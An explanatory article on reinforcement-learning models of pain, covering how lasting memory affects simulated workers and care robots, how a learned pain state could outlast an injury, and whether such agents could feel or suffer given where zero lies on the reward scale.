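With a lasting memory, 69% of the 2,000 floor layers worked longer and none stopped earlier. But 23% produced less over their careers. Some of them had knees that would have lasted to 65 anyway, and they turned down heavy work they could have done.

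In the care robot, the signal helped greatly, but lasting memory shortened its service by 34 months. The robot can calculate how gentle each activity is from its current motor signals, even if it has never tried the activity, so it does not need memory to find the gentle ones. It spent 44% of its time on the gentlest activity with a lasting memory, compared with 24% with a short one. Maass calls this over-protection. When Maass trained neural networks to control the robots instead of using a fixed decision rule, memory had no clear effect (p = 0.16), so the harm may be specific to that rule.

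Remembering pain indefinitely makes sense for the floor layer because knee wear in the model is permanent. If the knee could heal, the same memory would be harmful. The agent would keep remembering the pain it last felt doing any work it had given up, and would never find out that the work had become painless.

The trained networks have a more flexible memory, which makes relapse possible. It keeps a permanent record of the worst pain in each situation, plus a safety score that rises with painless exposure and fades without it. In simplified form,

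avoidance = worst pain − safety

Suppose the worst pain was 0.8, and that at each step safety loses 10% of its value but gains 0.1 if the agent has a painless exposure. After ten painless exposures, safety is 0.65 and avoidance has fallen to 0.15. If the agent then stays away for 20 steps, safety falls to 0.08 and avoidance rises to 0.72, although nothing has hurt the agent again. This resembles the return of fear after exposure therapy.

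These agents learn lasting avoidance and bad expectations from experience, but the signal stops when the harmful work stops. A simulated floor layer that has switched to gentler work retains what it learned about kneeling, but the model has no equivalent of a knee that keeps aching in bed.

### What it would take to acquire the state

Three conditions would allow a learner to acquire the negative signal along with the avoidance and the expectation:

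- The state of its body is hidden, so it can be wrong about whether it is injured.
- It learns a belief about that state from experience, and the belief lowers its reward even when it is resting.
- The belief leads it to avoid the actions that would provide evidence of recovery.

The agent with the injured limb can be extended to meet all three. Suppose that by the time the limb heals, the agent is 90% sure that it is still injured, and that its reward at every step is reduced by half of this probability, or 0.45. During the injury it learned to expect −1 − 0.45 = −1.45 from using the limb and −0.45 from resting. So it rests, receives the −0.45 it expects at every step, and gets no evidence that could change its belief. The loss continues even though the body no longer sends any signal of harm.

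Here the penalty does not push the agent to explore, because both of the agent's expectations already include it. In the earlier example, the penalty began after the agent had learned its values, so resting was worse than the agent expected.

Planning ahead might not free the agent either. Suppose again that using the limb is painless 20% of the time if it is injured and 80% of the time if it has healed. An agent that is 90% sure the limb is injured would put the chance of a painless try at 26%, which would lower its belief to 69%, and the chance of a painful one at 74%, which would raise it to 97%. Its belief would still average 90%, so it expects to lose 0.45 per step whether or not it tests the limb. It has a reason to test the limb only if what it learns could lead to better choices later.

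If something made this agent use the limb, the agent would recover. After six painless tries in a row, it would prefer using the limb to resting, and it would put the probability that the limb was injured well below 1%. Its condition would therefore pass the four tests of a learned pain state: experience produced it, it arose through learning, it outlasted the injury, and contrary experience would reverse it.

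This example shows that such a state is possible in principle, but its numbers were chosen to produce one. None of the studies described here trained an agent that acquired such a state. The agent in *Homeostasis after injury* comes closest, because its injury is hidden from it and it avoids evidence about the injury. But it doesn't learn how to behave. The researchers gave it the probabilities of the signals from healthy and injured bodies and calculated its best policy.

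Mahajan and colleagues discuss how a learner might acquire such a state without being given a model of injury. It would need a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next and so could learn to track a belief. Training the network would take a great deal of experience, including experience of the value of gathering information. An animal could not safely get that experience, because acting repeatedly while badly injured could kill it. They therefore think that people are probably born with some model of injury, which either is adjusted by experience or guides their learning.

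Designers can injure a simulated agent as often as they like. Maass trained the floor-layer networks for a million simulated years, or about 20,000 working lives. The harder requirement for artificial agents may be that their beliefs affect their reward. Designers usually calculate reward from what happens in the environment, so an agent that falsely believed it was injured would act differently but would not receive less reward while it rested.

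### Whether the agent would feel anything

Even if researchers trained such an agent, it might not be in pain, because IASP defines pain as an experience and a number subtracted from a reward is not obviously one. Petrowski and Gašić note that their "normal pain" and "chronic pain" do not represent actual clinical pain, and Maass writes that "nothing affective is implemented" in the memory. Dubey and colleagues treat an agent's subjective reward as its happiness, but acknowledge that this is simplistic and blurs the difference between liking something and wanting it.

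Testing the agent as researchers test animals would reveal little about whether it was in pain. Navratilova and colleagues found that injured rats preferred the place where their leg had gone numb, and inferred that the rats were in constant pain. An artificial agent would also learn to choose an action that removed its pain penalty, but its designers built it to increase its reward, and it would do the same if they had labelled the penalty "fuel cost". The rats' preference was informative because nobody had programmed it, and because rats have nervous systems much like ours.

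How much the likeness matters depends on what pain is. If pain is whatever plays a certain role in an agent's learning and behaviour, an agent that acquired this state would have part of what pain requires, but the state would lack much of the role that pain plays in people, such as seizing attention and seeming to come from a particular part of the body. If pain requires a living body or a certain kind of nervous system, copying more of its role in software would not produce pain. Experiments on learning cannot show which view is correct.

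### Where zero lies on the reward scale

Even if an agent could feel its rewards, a negative number would not show that it was suffering. The best chronic agent in the first row of the gridworld table spent about 4,140 of its 5,000 steps on the food, receiving 0 per step, and the rest elsewhere, receiving −0.70 per step. Its lifetime well-being was about −600. Given the same random choices, an agent with no pain penalty and initial values 70 higher would make exactly the same moves, but its lifetime total would be about +2,900, only because the designer put zero at a different point on the reward scale.

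Zero reward would have some meaning if the agent could quit. If ending the task gives a reward of 0, the agent will quit when it expects a negative total from continuing and carry on when it expects a positive one. But the sign of that total only shows how continuing compares with quitting, not whether either one feels bad.

Prediction errors don't depend on where zero lies, so the two gridworld agents have the same prediction error at every step. But an agent that loses 0.45 at every step and expects to do so has no prediction error. Judged by prediction error, its condition is neutral, and so is the condition of a patient whose back hurts every day exactly as much as they expect.
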